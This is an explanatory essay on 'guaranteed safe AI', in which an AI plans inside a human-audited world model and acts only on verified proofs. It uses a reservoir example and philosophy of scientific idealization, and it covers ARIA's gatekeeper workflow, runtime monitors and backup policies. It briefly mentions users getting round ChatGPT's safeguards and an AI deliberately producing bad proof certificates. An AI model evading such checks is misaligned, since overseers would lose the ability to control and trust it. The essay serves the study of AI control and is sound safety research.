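# Deliberately idealized world models as a basis for verifiable safe planning

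## What it means to plan inside a simplified model and prove the plan safe

Several proposals in AI safety would have an AI system plan inside a mathematical model of its surroundings and act only on plans that come with a proof of safety. People write the model, or at least check it, so they know what it assumes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the idea and calls these approaches "guaranteed safe AI". The proof is about the model, which deliberately leaves some things out and gets others wrong, as any model of a river or a power grid does, because nobody could use it otherwise. This raises the question of when a proof about a model known to be false is evidence about the world.

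Proof appeals to these researchers because testing can find faults but gives little confidence that none exist. Developers test their most capable models by asking them a finite list of questions, or by having skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues point to ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months and whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release. A proof covers every case within the model, including cases that nobody thought to try. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Much of that theory is idealized (it treats steel as perfectly elastic, for instance), so false models can support safe structures, although it is hard to know when they do.

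### World model, specification, verifier

The framework has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how a system's surroundings change, including in response to the system's own actions. A safety specification defines precisely, in the model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that checks either a proof that a plan meets the specification in the model or a bound on the probability that it does. The plan may be a fixed sequence of actions or a rule for choosing actions based on what the system observes.

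A reservoir will serve as the running example. It holds 100 units of water and starts at 50. Every hour a planner sets the outflow, anywhere from 0 to 20 units. The specification is that the level must stay between 0 and 100 for 24 hours. Those 24 hours are the horizon, the length of time that the guarantee covers. In the world model exactly 10 units flow in every hour, so

next level = present level + 10 − outflow.

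The plan is a constant outflow of 10, and the proof takes two lines. The level starts at 50. If it is 50 in any hour, then it is 50 + 10 − 10 = 50 in the next, so it always stays between 0 and 100. A verifier would accept this plan. It would also accept a constant outflow of 12, which drains the reservoir to 2 units by the end of the day, because 2 is still above 0. We therefore can't tell from the verifier's acceptance alone how close a plan comes to the limits.

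A verifier needs a world model because people want to specify the effects of an AI system's outputs. Without one, it can check only the relation between the system's inputs and outputs, for example that the system never requests an outflow above 20. To check that the reservoir does not overflow, it needs a model of how outflow affects the water level.

For the reservoir, the specification is a pair of inequalities. A specification is much harder to write when it must rule out "harm", a word with disputed edge cases whose application depends on many kinds of facts about the world. Translation into formal language is also a weak point. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on checking the plans of AI agents built on language models. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the models' translations from plain language into a standard planning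 language had the right meaning. The review found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for whole tasks.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from level 0, which provides no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which provides a sound bound with a proof short enough for a person to read and check. They regard only the top three levels as strong.

In an appendix they also put the framework into symbols. With S for the states of the world, A for actions and O for observations, a world model is a function

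m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).

Here Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets of them. Given a state and an action, the model returns a set of distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes. The distributions express chance, and the set allows for nondeterminism, where a model lists what may happen next without giving probabilities. The reservoir model is the trivial case, with one distribution that puts all its weight on one outcome. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of plan and model, and the verifier computes that number or a range for it. A guaranteed safe system consists of a plan, a model, a specification and a verifier, where the verifier's output falls in a permissible range.

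The real reservoir is not on the list.

### What the proof promises

The guarantee is therefore that the plan is safe if the real reservoir behaves as the model allows. The verifier proves that every behavior the model allows under the plan meets the specification. Someone has to establish separately that the model allows whatever the real reservoir does under the plan, because the verifier's proof covers only the model.

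None of this is controversial. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 conference participants, says that formal verification gives a full guarantee "given specified assumptions". It adds that current methods cannot yet give strong assurance about how the most capable AI systems behave. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which covers the documents developers use to argue that a system is safe, lists the match between the verified model and the implemented system as one mark of good formal evidence.

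For an idealized model, though, the separate claim about the world is false. No river delivers exactly 10 units every hour, but the plan may still be safe. If the inflow varies by up to 2 units per hour either way, the level can drift by at most 48 units in 24 hours, so it stays between 2 and 98, and the constant outflow of 10 still meets the specification. The original proof doesn't show this, because it assumes an inflow of exactly 10. Showing it took a further calculation based on how wrong the model could be.

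An idealization is a deliberate falsehood or simplification that keeps a model usable, such as the exact inflow of 10. An abstraction leaves out detail without asserting anything false, as when the model has no variable for water temperature. De-idealization means putting the omitted or distorted detail back to check whether the result still holds, as with the wobble of 2 units. If the inflow is 11 where the model has 10, the equation is right but one of its numbers is wrong. If the reservoir also leaks, the equation lacks a term, which is a structural error.

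Dalrymple and colleagues address the link between model and world in the last clause of their definition. The world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, should conservatively over-approximate them, which means allowing everything the real system can do and possibly more. A model that allows any inflow from 8 to 12 would do that for a river whose flow never leaves that range. They do not ask for a complete model. The detail needed depends on the specification and on how people will use the system, and they note that a more abstract model may be easier to verify but predict less accurately.

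This demand is strict, and it conflicts with ordinary idealization. A hydrologist who writes down an inflow of 10 has picked a typical value, but an over-approximation has to include the extremes. Although the exact-inflow model is much the easier of the two to reason about, it fails the demand because it allows only one of the river's many possible futures.

A model can be exact when the environment is itself software with declared rules, because a program can reproduce those rules perfectly. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes models of this kind and concludes that they move the gap between model and world to another part of the system. The predicted steps no longer contain errors, and any remaining error is in the specification or in perception, where the system turns the physical scene into symbols. For example, a reservoir controller with perfect equations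 would still plan from a wrong reading if its gauge were stuck.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues sort the ways to obtain a world model into six levels. The right-hand column applies each level to the reservoir.

| Level | World model | What it might be for the reservoir |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | A controller trained on old gate records |
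| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the level and that nobody can read |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models humans have made | A system that proposes rainfall-and-runoff models and gives due weight to the hydrologists' own |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | A rainfall-and-runoff model that hydrologists have read from end to end |
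| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | A flow model with a proof connecting it to the physics of water |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A controller that works whatever the river does |

The levels are ordered by how much safety each approach would give if it succeeded, but success is less certain at higher levels. No reservoir with a finite outlet can reach level 5, because some possible river is too big for it. Level 5 makes more sense for narrow components, and the framework lets designers mix levels within one system, with stronger models for the engineering and weaker ones for the social surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues call level 4 "very ambitious". They argue that the best current physics is completely accurate within certain domains, so a proof relative to it would be as good as a proof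 about reality, provided that the specification also keeps the system inside those domains. They expect this to require an immense amount of computation.

At the lower end, a level 1 simulator may predict very well and still be a poor basis for a guarantee. Yu's (2026) review of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models*, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

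Level 3 does not indicate whether a model's assumptions are close enough to the truth for the job. Experts could audit the constant-inflow model in a minute, and all of them would know that it is false. An audit makes the assumptions visible to people who can judge them, but deciding whether they are accurate enough is a separate step.

### The gatekeeper workflow

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a funding programme on these ideas. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, described a workflow around a "gatekeeper", which lets an autonomous AI system operate only within guardrails that people have agreed on for a given application.

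AI systems help human experts model the parts of the world that matter for one task, drawing on scientific papers, spreadsheets, engineering drawings and measurements. The experts review and edit the model, then use it to write a quantitative specification, such as a limit on the probability that the AI system injures someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. A training process then adapts a powerful AI model into a controller that is comparatively easy to verify, and other AI systems search for a proof that the controller meets the specification. If they find one, they output a certificate detailed enough for a simple, formally verified program to check, and the controller is allowed to act only if the certificate passes.

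Nobody has to trust the AI that searches for a proof, because checking a proof is routine even when finding it takes great ingenuity. The check rejects bad certificates, whether the AI produced them by mistake or on purpose. ARIA later dropped its own machine-learning work because Dalrymple expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive soon by default, as he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Others are pursuing related ideas. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model of their environment while building a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can work with.

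When proofs are easy to produce, the main remaining concerns are the model and the specification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, of May 2026, Ammann accepts that as proof search scales up, people increasingly have to trust the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, and must audit them with care. Kolly and Segerie had already named the assumption about the model in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of an earlier and more ambitious version of the plan, which Dalrymple proofread. Their Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis holds that people can build a simulation precise enough that good behaviour inside it ensures good behaviour outside. They say the plan depends on this hypothesis, and they list its open difficulties.

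ARIA's original thesis also included two safeguards in case the model was wrong. A runtime monitor would check during operation whether the world still behaved as the model predicted. A backup policy, less capable but safe in a wider range of situations, would take over when verification of the main policy failed. Dalrymple and colleagues explain the need for a backup with the example of a self-driving car, whose controller cannot safely be switched off while the car is moving. In that example, the monitor checks whether the car is still within its operating domain, the stated conditions under which the designers intend the model to hold.

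Dalrymple was also selective about where to try this first. A suitable application had to be "known in principle", meaning scientifically well understood, and "predictable in principle", meaning that small differences in starting conditions do not swamp the forecast. Balancing an electricity grid was one candidate. A simplified model has a good chance of being accurate enough for applications that meet these criteria, so success there would be weaker evidence about applications that don't.

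### Why the model has to be simple

One reason to simplify the model is that people have to audit it. The verifier checks plans against the model, and everyone downstream treats the model as ground truth about what can happen, so teams of people have to be able to read it. Dalrymple therefore requires a modelling language that humans can understand and that suits formal methods. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an interpretable world model may be easier to get than an interpretable policy, because a model can be far simpler than the plans made with it. They compare this to chess, where the rules fit on a page but a winning strategy does not.

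Computation also limits how detailed the model can be. If the reservoir's level takes whole-number values, the model has 101 states. A river system with ten such reservoirs has 101^10, or about 10^20, which is too many for a verifier to check one by one. Verifiers have more efficient methods, but this growth remains a problem. Kolly and Segerie note that simulating a whole room from the molecules up is infeasible. In their version of the plan, the model includes chemistry only when someone in the room is doing chemistry.

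Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it could be both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence. They propose a nondeterministic model, which includes a range of things people might do, and the plan must be safe for all of them. This keeps the model readable but makes it less precise.

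Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated for this approach. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as the knowledge does. Second, an AI that could reliably carry out elaborate dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. The third reply seems right, and it identifies a real advantage over testing, which relies on assumptions just as much but leaves them harder to find. The second is weaker, because the accurate models it points to might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can read. At its stronger levels, the framework needs accurate models that people can audit, and its proponents concede that for human behaviour there may be a trade-off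 between accuracy and auditability.

### Correct proofs that give no assurance

A vacuous guarantee is a correct proof that gives no useful assurance about the real system. It can arise in three ways, and the reservoir example can illustrate each.

The model may allow too much. If the engineers, to be cautious, let the hourly inflow be anything from 0 to 40, the reservoir can gain 20 units an hour even with the gates fully open. It can then pass 100 in the third hour, so no plan meets the specification. A verifier that reports a range could put the probability of staying safe between 0 and 1, which is true of any plan and therefore uninformative. Rejecting every plan isn't a cautious option either, because the gates have to be in some position. Nondeterministic models of people carry the same risk, because very few plans will pass if the model lets anybody do anything.

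The error bound may also grow until the proof no longer guarantees safety. If the inflow can differ from 10 by up to 3 units, the possible drift under the constant plan is 48 units after 16 hours and 51 after 17, so the guarantee runs out in the seventeenth hour. Probabilistic guarantees also weaken with time. Dalrymple and colleagues give the rule that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a proof for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. At an error rate of 1 percent an hour, this lower bound is 79 percent for a day, 18 percent for a week and less than 0.1 percent for thirty days. The real probability may be far higher, but the proof doesn't establish that. Shorter horizons help, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next. The rule also needs a value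 for ε, which has to come from evidence about the river because no verifier can supply it.

Harm may also come through something that is not in the model. If the dam cracks, water leaves by a route for which the equation has no term, the level falls below zero on the model's scale, and the real reservoir enters a state the model does not allow. Harm can occur even when every assumption is true and the plan meets its specification. Suppose the inflow and outflow are both 10 and the level stays at 50 all day, exactly as in the proof, but the released water sweeps away a footbridge downstream. The clause about modelling all relevant effects does not, as written, catch this, because it covers only effects relevant to the specification, and this specification mentions only the level. Somebody therefore has to identify the danger to the footbridge before the proof begins.

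## Kinds of idealization and when their results carry over to the world

The exact-inflow model of the reservoir is false, but its conclusion about the constant outflow of 10 still held when the inflow varied by 2 units an hour. Scientists often get usable results from false models, and philosophers of science have argued since at least the 1960s about why this works and when it stops working. Their accounts address explanation and prediction in fields such as physics, biology and economics, so they need some adaptation before they apply to safety proofs.

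Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) sorts idealizations by the modeler's reason for making them. In Galilean idealization, the modeler simplifies a model to make it manageable and intends to restore the detail later. Minimalist idealization keeps only the main causes of a phenomenon, with no plan to restore the rest. Multiple-models idealization uses several models that are false in different ways. Each kind has a different condition that must hold before anyone should trust its results.

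### Putting the detail back

Galileo studied falling bodies as if air did not resist them. The philosopher Ernan McMullin, whose 1985 essay gave Galilean idealization its name, argued that scientists can justify such a model by correcting it step by step. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, gives the algebra for a falling body. Without air, its speed after t seconds is v = gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If air slows the body in proportion to its speed, with friction coefficient k, then

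v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

The first term is the simple formula, and the rest are corrections. With k at 0.1 per second, the simple formula overstates the speed by about 5 percent after one second. After ten seconds it gives 98 metres per second, while the corrected formula gives 62. The correction therefore justifies using the simple formula for short falls and shows when to stop using it.

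For a safety proof, the matching test is whether the plan still passes when the omitted detail is restored. A verifier using the exact-inflow model accepts all three of these reservoir plans: a constant outflow of 10, a constant outflow of 12, and a plan that keeps the gates shut for five hours until the reservoir reaches exactly 100, then releases 10 an hour. Now let the inflow differ from 10 by up to w units in any hour. The constant outflow of 10 stays safe as long as 24w is at most 50, so it tolerates a w of up to about 2.08. The outflow of 12 ends the day with only 2 units left under exact inflow, so it tolerates a w of only about 0.08. The plan that fills the reservoir tolerates no error.

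*Deidealization* (Knuuttila and Morgan, 2019) repeats the philosopher Robert Batterman's point that this defence of idealization is odd, because it justifies a falsehood by the prospect of removing it. A physicist can perhaps accept that, since little depends on the model in the meantime, but a safety proof needs the correction before anyone acts on the plan.

### Leaving out what makes no difference

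According to Boyle's law, a gas at constant temperature shrinks to half its volume when the pressure doubles. One common explanation of the law assumes that gas molecules never collide, although real ones collide constantly. In his 2008 book *Depth*, Michael Strevens argues that this assumption does not weaken the explanation, because collisions make no difference to whether the law holds. He adds that by setting collisions to zero, the modeler tells the reader that they are irrelevant. Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, quoted by Knuuttila and Morgan, use a looser standard and call an idealization "harmless" if correcting it would not much change the predicted effect.

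On this view, a safety proof also requires a proof that the omitted factors cannot change whether the specified harm occurs. That could be much easier than modeling the factors, because a crude bound on their effect may be enough, but the bound has to cover all of them together. Suppose that evaporation and seepage each take 0.05 units an hour from the reservoir. Under the constant outflow of 12, either one alone leaves 0.8 units at the end of the day, but both together take 2.4 units and the reservoir runs dry. Knuuttila and Morgan warn of this problem in economics, where individually negligible factors can matter in combination once people apply the model. Under the constant outflow of 10, the same two losses leave 47.6 units. Whether an omission is harmless therefore depends on the plan and on what else the modeler left out.

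Angela Potochnik is more permissive than Strevens. In a 2017 book she argued that idealizations are "rampant" in science and that scientists mostly leave them unchecked, because often no one is trying to make the representation more accurate. One of her examples is a passenger rail map that spaces the stations evenly along a straight line. Showing the correct distances would make the map worse for passengers. In *Idealization and Many Aims*, she adds that researchers can gain understanding by idealizing even factors that make a difference, if those factors are unimportant to their immediate interests.

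I think this works for rail maps and much less well for dams.

What a model may leave out depends on the interests of its builders, who are not always the people at risk. An engineer who wants to explain the water level can ignore the river below the dam, but that river matters to someone crossing the footbridge. Potochnik's account implies that we should test whether the simplification distorts anything the people at risk care about, but no verifier can run that test.

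### When the ideal system has properties of its own

Norton uses the word "idealization" more narrowly than most. For him, an approximation is an inexact description of the real system, while an idealization is a second system, real or imaginary, with some properties that inexactly describe the first. The formula v = gt, applied to a stone falling through air, is an approximation. A stone falling in a vacuum, which obeys the formula exactly, is an idealization. A world model is an idealization in this sense, because the verifier proves things about a separate, imaginary reservoir.

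The imaginary system can have properties that the real one lacks. In Norton's everyday example, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block when studying how it stacks, but not how it floats. His mathematical examples are more worrying, because the ideal system is the limit of a series of realistic ones and still misrepresents them all. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The limit of the stretching is an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. Similarly, every finite row of masses joined by springs conserves energy and behaves deterministically, but an infinite row can start moving with no cause. A theorem about the infinite row may therefore be false of every row that anyone could build.

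The plan that fills the reservoir to the brim has the same defect. As the error w shrinks towards zero, the real level gets arbitrarily close to the modeled level of 100, but for every w above zero the river can still push it over the limit. The plan is safe only when w is exactly zero. "Safe" is a yes-or-no property, so it can change abruptly at w = 0 even when all the measured quantities converge smoothly. A very accurate model is therefore not enough to pass Norton's test. The property that the verifier proved must also hold in slightly less ideal systems, as it does when the plan leaves a margin.

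### Agreement among false models

Weather forecasters compare several models that simplify the atmosphere in different ways, and they trust a forecast more when the models agree. The biologist Richard Levins defended the same approach in population biology in 1966. He thought no model of a population could be general, realistic and precise at once, and advised biologists to study a problem using several models with different simplifications. If the models agreed, the result probably did not depend on the details of any one of them.

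Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models establishes a result only if one of them is known to be true. If all of them may be false, they may agree because of something they share.

The reservoir illustrates the objection. Suppose engineers build three models of it, one with a steady inflow of 10, one with an inflow of 12 by day and 8 by night, and one with an inflow that varies at random between 8 and 12. The constant outflow of 10 is safe in all three, but none of them includes a leak. If the real reservoir loses 3 units an hour through a crack, this outflow will drain it in the seventeenth hour.

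How much evidence is agreement, then? A standard measure is the ratio

P(the models agree | no leak) / P(the models agree | leak).

The models would agree whether or not the reservoir leaks, because none of them includes a term for leakage. The two probabilities are therefore equal, the ratio is 1, and the agreement is no evidence about leaks. Adding more models without a leakage term would not change that. Agreement does count against errors in the timing of the inflow, because the models differ on it. The models could also provide evidence about leaks if the engineers fitted them to gauge records from this reservoir, since a leak would have affected those records. But that evidence would come from the records, and one well-fitted model might have been enough.

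In a 2006 article on robustness, Weisberg replied to Orzack and Sober by stating what the agreeing models have in common and making the result conditional on it. His example is the Volterra principle from ecology. Many different models of predators and prey imply that a poison which kills both will raise the proportion of prey. The models share a certain structure, so the principle is that the poison has this effect wherever that structure exists and nothing else interferes. Ecologists have to observe a particular field to find out whether it has the structure. This seems the right way to treat a safety proof too. The shared omission becomes a premise, such as "water leaves only through the gates", which someone can check by inspecting the dam.

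Engineers can also use Orzack and Sober's condition to verify a plan without knowing which model is true. If they can show that their set of models includes a true one, then a plan that is safe in every model is safe in the world. This is why the world model of Dalrymple and colleagues returns a set of distributions. It is difficult to show that the set is wide enough to include the truth.

### Good enough for a purpose

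The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2020 that people should judge a model by its adequacy for a purpose rather than its overall likeness to the target, because adequacy also depends on who uses the model, how they use it and in what circumstances. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, give an example that fits her view well, although they use it to make a different point. A stick figure is good enough for studying how arms and legs swing when a person walks, but useless for studying facial expressions.

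The purpose of a safety proof is to establish one specification, over one horizon, in one operating domain. Whether a model is adequate for that purpose also depends on the plan. If the river stays within 2 units of its usual flow, the exact-inflow model is adequate for approving a constant outflow of 10, but not for approving the plan that fills the reservoir to the brim. In the gatekeeper workflow, experts approve the model before the AI has produced a controller, so they have to judge its adequacy for plans that nobody has seen yet.

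| Account | What would have to be true of a safety proof | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Galilean idealization (McMullin) | The plan still passes when modelers restore the detail | Nobody knows how to restore it |
| Difference-making (Strevens) | The omitted factors together cannot bring about the specified harm | Small omissions add up |
| Multiple models (Weisberg) | The plan passes in every model, and the set includes one that is true | All the models share an omission |
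| Ideal systems (Norton) | The proved property also holds in slightly less ideal systems | The plan is safe only at zero error |
| Permanent idealization (Potochnik) | The distortion affects nothing that people at risk care about | The modelers' interests are too narrow |
| Adequacy for purpose (Parker) | The model suits this specification, plan, horizon and operating domain | Someone reuses the model for another job |

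### Whether anyone can put the detail back

The Galilean test is the most natural of these for an engineer, but philosophers have criticized it more than the others. Knuuttila and Morgan doubt that de-idealizing a model usually means reversing earlier simplifications. They draw their cases from economics, where officials and citizens expect models to be practically useful.

Adding omitted causes to a model can be difficult because they may depend on each other and on the causes already in it, so a modeler who adds one has to revise the rest. Models also have to be mathematically coherent, and some assumptions are there only to make a derivation work, so it is unclear what a more realistic version of them would be. Knuuttila and Morgan give the example of Frank Knight's "economic man", an imaginary agent to whom Knight gave perfect knowledge and perfect foresight in 1921. Making this agent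 realistic would take more than adding some ignorance, because Knight later concluded that it was really a slot machine, with no intelligence or reasoning power. A realistic version would need both, and Knuuttila and Morgan call supplying them "a considerable problem in artificial intelligence". Dalrymple and colleagues met the same obstacle when they doubted that a readable model of human behaviour could be highly accurate.

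Knuuttila and Morgan also think that philosophers are wrong about how scientists build models. Scientists often start with something simple, perhaps a model borrowed from another field, and seldom start with a full picture and simplify it, so there is no list of omissions to work back through. People who use a family of models take many of its assumptions for granted and never write them down. This makes audits harder, because a hydrologist who reads a world model can judge the assumptions it states but may well share the modeler's blind spots about the others.

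Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that many of the best scientific models are distorted as wholes, so nobody can separate their accurate parts from their inaccurate ones. If he is right about a given model, both the difference-making test and the Galilean test fail, because nobody can isolate what an omitted factor contributes. By contrast, Peruzzi and Cevolani (2021), in *Defending De-idealization in Economic Modeling*, use three models from the theory of industrial organization to argue that economists can and do replace idealized assumptions with more realistic ones.

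Luo and Chua accept much of the criticism but think it is misdirected. Physicists learn where an idealized model works by comparing it with a less idealized one. Nobody can turn a model back into a complete representation of the world, because nobody has one. Luo and Chua describe several ways of making the comparison, some of which would be much more useful to a verifier than others.

The strictest way stays within one family of equations. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract each other. The van der Waals equation,

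(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

adds a constant a for the attraction and a constant b for the volume of the molecules. Setting both to zero gives back the ideal gas law, and at low pressure and high temperature the two equations nearly agree. This kind of comparison produces error terms, which an engineer could turn into a bound for a proof. Luo and Chua concede that it is often unavailable, and that when physicists do find one they have often needed it for years.

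Another way is to look for the same feature in a different and more realistic family of models. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that the singularities in them, where the theory breaks down, were products of that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then derived singularities from much more general conditions, without the symmetry. Safety results, too, can sometimes be proved again from weaker assumptions. Under the constant outflow of 10, the reservoir is safe whenever the total inflow so far stays within 50 units of ten times the number of hours. That proof needs no hourly limit, so it covers a storm that delivers 40 units in one hour if the rest of the day is ordinary. In other cases, though, Luo and Chua ask only that a feature persist "more or less" from one family of models to another, which is too imprecise for a verifier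 to use.

Modelers can also compare successive versions of a model with a growing body of measurements, and treat the remaining gap as an estimate of the error. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom falsely has electrons circling the nucleus in definite orbits, but it predicted to three figures a constant governing hydrogen's spectrum. Refinements brought further successes, but physicists then found discrepancies elsewhere that no refinement removed, and these helped persuade them to abandon the model. Physicists at first dismissed the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets pointing up or down. They came to accept it in the 1960s, partly because it described gases near their critical point better than its rivals did. For one quantity, the measured value was about 4.2, the older models gave 3 and the Ising model gave 5.2. Being off by 1.0 instead of 1.2 can be a good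 reason to prefer a theory, especially alongside other successes, but it doesn't justify a guarantee.

The size of the modeled system also matters. The philosopher Roberto Torretti argued in 2000 that physicists can correct their models of small systems piece by piece, but that this is hard to do for models of the whole universe, because the corrections would have to account for the full complexity of everything in it. Weatherall (2025), in *Spacetime Models for Cosmology*, replies that cosmologists have made progress with partial corrections, and that their models describe the universe at very large scales and need not describe everything in it. Both points support Dalrymple's choice of narrow applications such as an electricity grid. A world model for an AI system that acts throughout society would face a problem closer to the one Torretti describes, and it would have to include the small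 scales at which people live.

### From explanation to guarantee

All of these accounts allow exceptions that would break a guarantee. The ideal gas law fails badly when a gas is about to turn liquid, but it still explains how ordinary gases behave. A model of the reservoir whose verdicts were right on 999 days out of 1,000 would be an excellent forecasting tool, but over thirty years of daily use it would be wrong about eleven times. Its accuracy in typical conditions is little evidence of how it will perform on those eleven days, and in a chaotic system even a tiny error in the model's structure can ruin a forecast.

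Scientists also have time to correct their mistakes. Luo and Chua recount how an early calculation from Newton's law of gravity gave only about half the observed rate at which the moon's orbit turns. Some people began to doubt the law, but nobody was hurt before Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation further and removed the discrepancy. People relying on a safety proof do not have this time if the first sign of an error is the harm itself. They can still collect small discrepancies in ordinary quantities, such as the hourly water level, and hope that these give warning of larger ones.

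A guarantee is less demanding than an explanation in one respect, because only errors in the dangerous direction matter. The vacuum formula always overstates the speed of a falling stone, so a helmet that withstands the stone at that speed will withstand it at its real speed, however inaccurate the formula is. The reservoir is harder because it can both run dry and overflow. Overestimating the inflow hides the danger of running dry, and underestimating it hides the danger of overflow, so no single inflow figure is cautious about both.

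## Models that allow everything the real system can do

A world model can account for both dangers at once by allowing a range of inflows. Suppose the river never delivers less than 5 or more than 15 units an hour. A model that allows any inflow from 5 to 15 then includes everything the river will actually do, along with much that it never will. This is a sound over-approximation, the kind of model that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for.

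Any plan that is safe in such a model is also safe in the real reservoir. The proof is short and shows exactly which facts about the world someone has to establish.

### Why safety carries over

The model includes only the reservoir's level, while the real reservoir also has a temperature, a bed of silt and a rusty gate. To compare the two, we need a rule that matches real states with the model states that stand for them. The obvious rule matches each real state with its level. Computer scientists call such a rule a simulation relation if it meets three conditions.

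1. Some starting state of the model stands for the real starting state.
2. Whenever a model state stands for the present real state, and the real system can move to a new state under some action, the model can move under the same action to a state that stands for the new one.
3. Any model state that stands for a harmful real state violates the specification.

Suppose a plan is safe in the model but leads to harm in the real reservoir after, say, 30 hours. By the first condition, the model can start where the reservoir starts. By the second, it can match the reservoir hour by hour up to the thirtieth. The plan takes the same actions in both, as long as the model allows every reading the real gauge might give. By the third condition, the model's thirtieth state violates the specification. This contradicts the verifier's proof that no run of the model under this plan violates it, so the plan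 cannot lead to harm in the real reservoir.

Dalrymple and colleagues put the second condition into one line, in a footnote about models that are sound abstractions of physics. Let f be the real dynamics, g the model's dynamics, and a the relation that gives the model states for each real state. The model is sound if

(f, then a) ⪯ (a, then g).

On the left, the world takes a step and we look up the model states for the result. On the right, we look up the model states first, and then the model takes a step. The sign ⪯ means that the right side allows everything the left side can produce.

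The proof works for any number of steps, so the guarantee does not weaken over time, as it does under the (1 − ε)^n rule. This holds only if the second condition has no exceptions. If the river sometimes leaves the range, engineers must again estimate how often that happens.

### Claims that do not carry over

With inflow between 5 and 15 and a constant outflow of 10, the model's level can rise from 50 to 60 in two hours, but the real level may never reach 60, because the real river may never deliver more than 10. The safety proof holds for the real system because it covers every run of the model, and those include every run the real system can have. A proof that the level can reach 60 needs only one run, which may be one that the modelers added out of caution and that the real system can't produce.

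Some of the guarantees people want from AI systems are claims of this second sort. For example, "The operators can always take back control of the gates" means that a certain course of action stays open. If the override works in every state of the model, a verifier will confirm the claim whether or not the real override works. Proving the claim for the real system requires an under-approximation, a model that allows only what the real system can do.

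Claims that something good must eventually happen concern every run, so they can carry over from the model to the real system, but a wide model makes them hard to prove. For example, we can't prove that the reservoir will refill if the model allows the inflow to stay at 5 forever.

Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" for the most important specifications of correct behaviour in general. Researchers in formal methods use it more strictly, for claims that nothing bad happens. If such a claim is proved for an over-approximate model, it also holds for the real system. Any other claims in the specification need a separate argument.

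### How wide the range can be

With the constant outflow of 10, the level can drift by up to 5 units an hour in either direction. After 10 hours it can be anywhere from 0 to 100, and in the eleventh hour it may leave that range, so the proof covers only 10 hours of the day.

A plan that responds to the level does much better in the same model. Under this plan, the gates release 20 units an hour when the level is above 60, nothing when it is below 40, and 10 otherwise. If the level starts at 50, it stays between 35 and 65 forever, which can be shown by checking three cases.

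- Between 40 and 60, the level changes by at most 5, so it ends the hour between 35 and 65.
- Above 60, it falls by 5 to 15. From 65 or less, it ends between 45 and 60.
- Below 40, it rises by 5 to 15. From 35 or more, it ends between 40 and 55.

The rule also tolerates a poor gauge. If readings are off by up to 2 units, the level stays between 33 and 67.

A model that allows any inflow from 0 to 30 is too cautious, as was the earlier model that allowed up to 40. Even with the gates fully open, the level can rise by 10 an hour, so no plan can be proved safe for more than five hours.

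| Inflow the model allows | Plan | How long the proof lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 15 | Constant outflow of 10 | 10 hours |
| 5 to 15 | Release 20 above 60, nothing below 40, otherwise 10 | Indefinitely |
| 0 to 20 | Release whatever stands above 80 | Indefinitely |
| 0 to 21 | The best possible | 50 hours |
| 0 to 30 | The best possible | 5 hours |

The guarantee changes abruptly at 20 because that is the capacity of the gates. Up to 20, making the model more cautious leaves the guarantee indefinite, but at 21 it lasts only about two days. How cautious a model can be and still be useful therefore depends on how strongly the plan can act on the world, so a bigger outlet would allow a wider model.

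### Coarser models that stay sound

A verifier that tried every level and inflow separately would take too long on anything larger than one reservoir. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing computer programs, avoids this by calculating with sets of values and always rounding outward. The second thesis of ARIA's programme includes it among the forms of evidence that the programme's tools are meant to handle.

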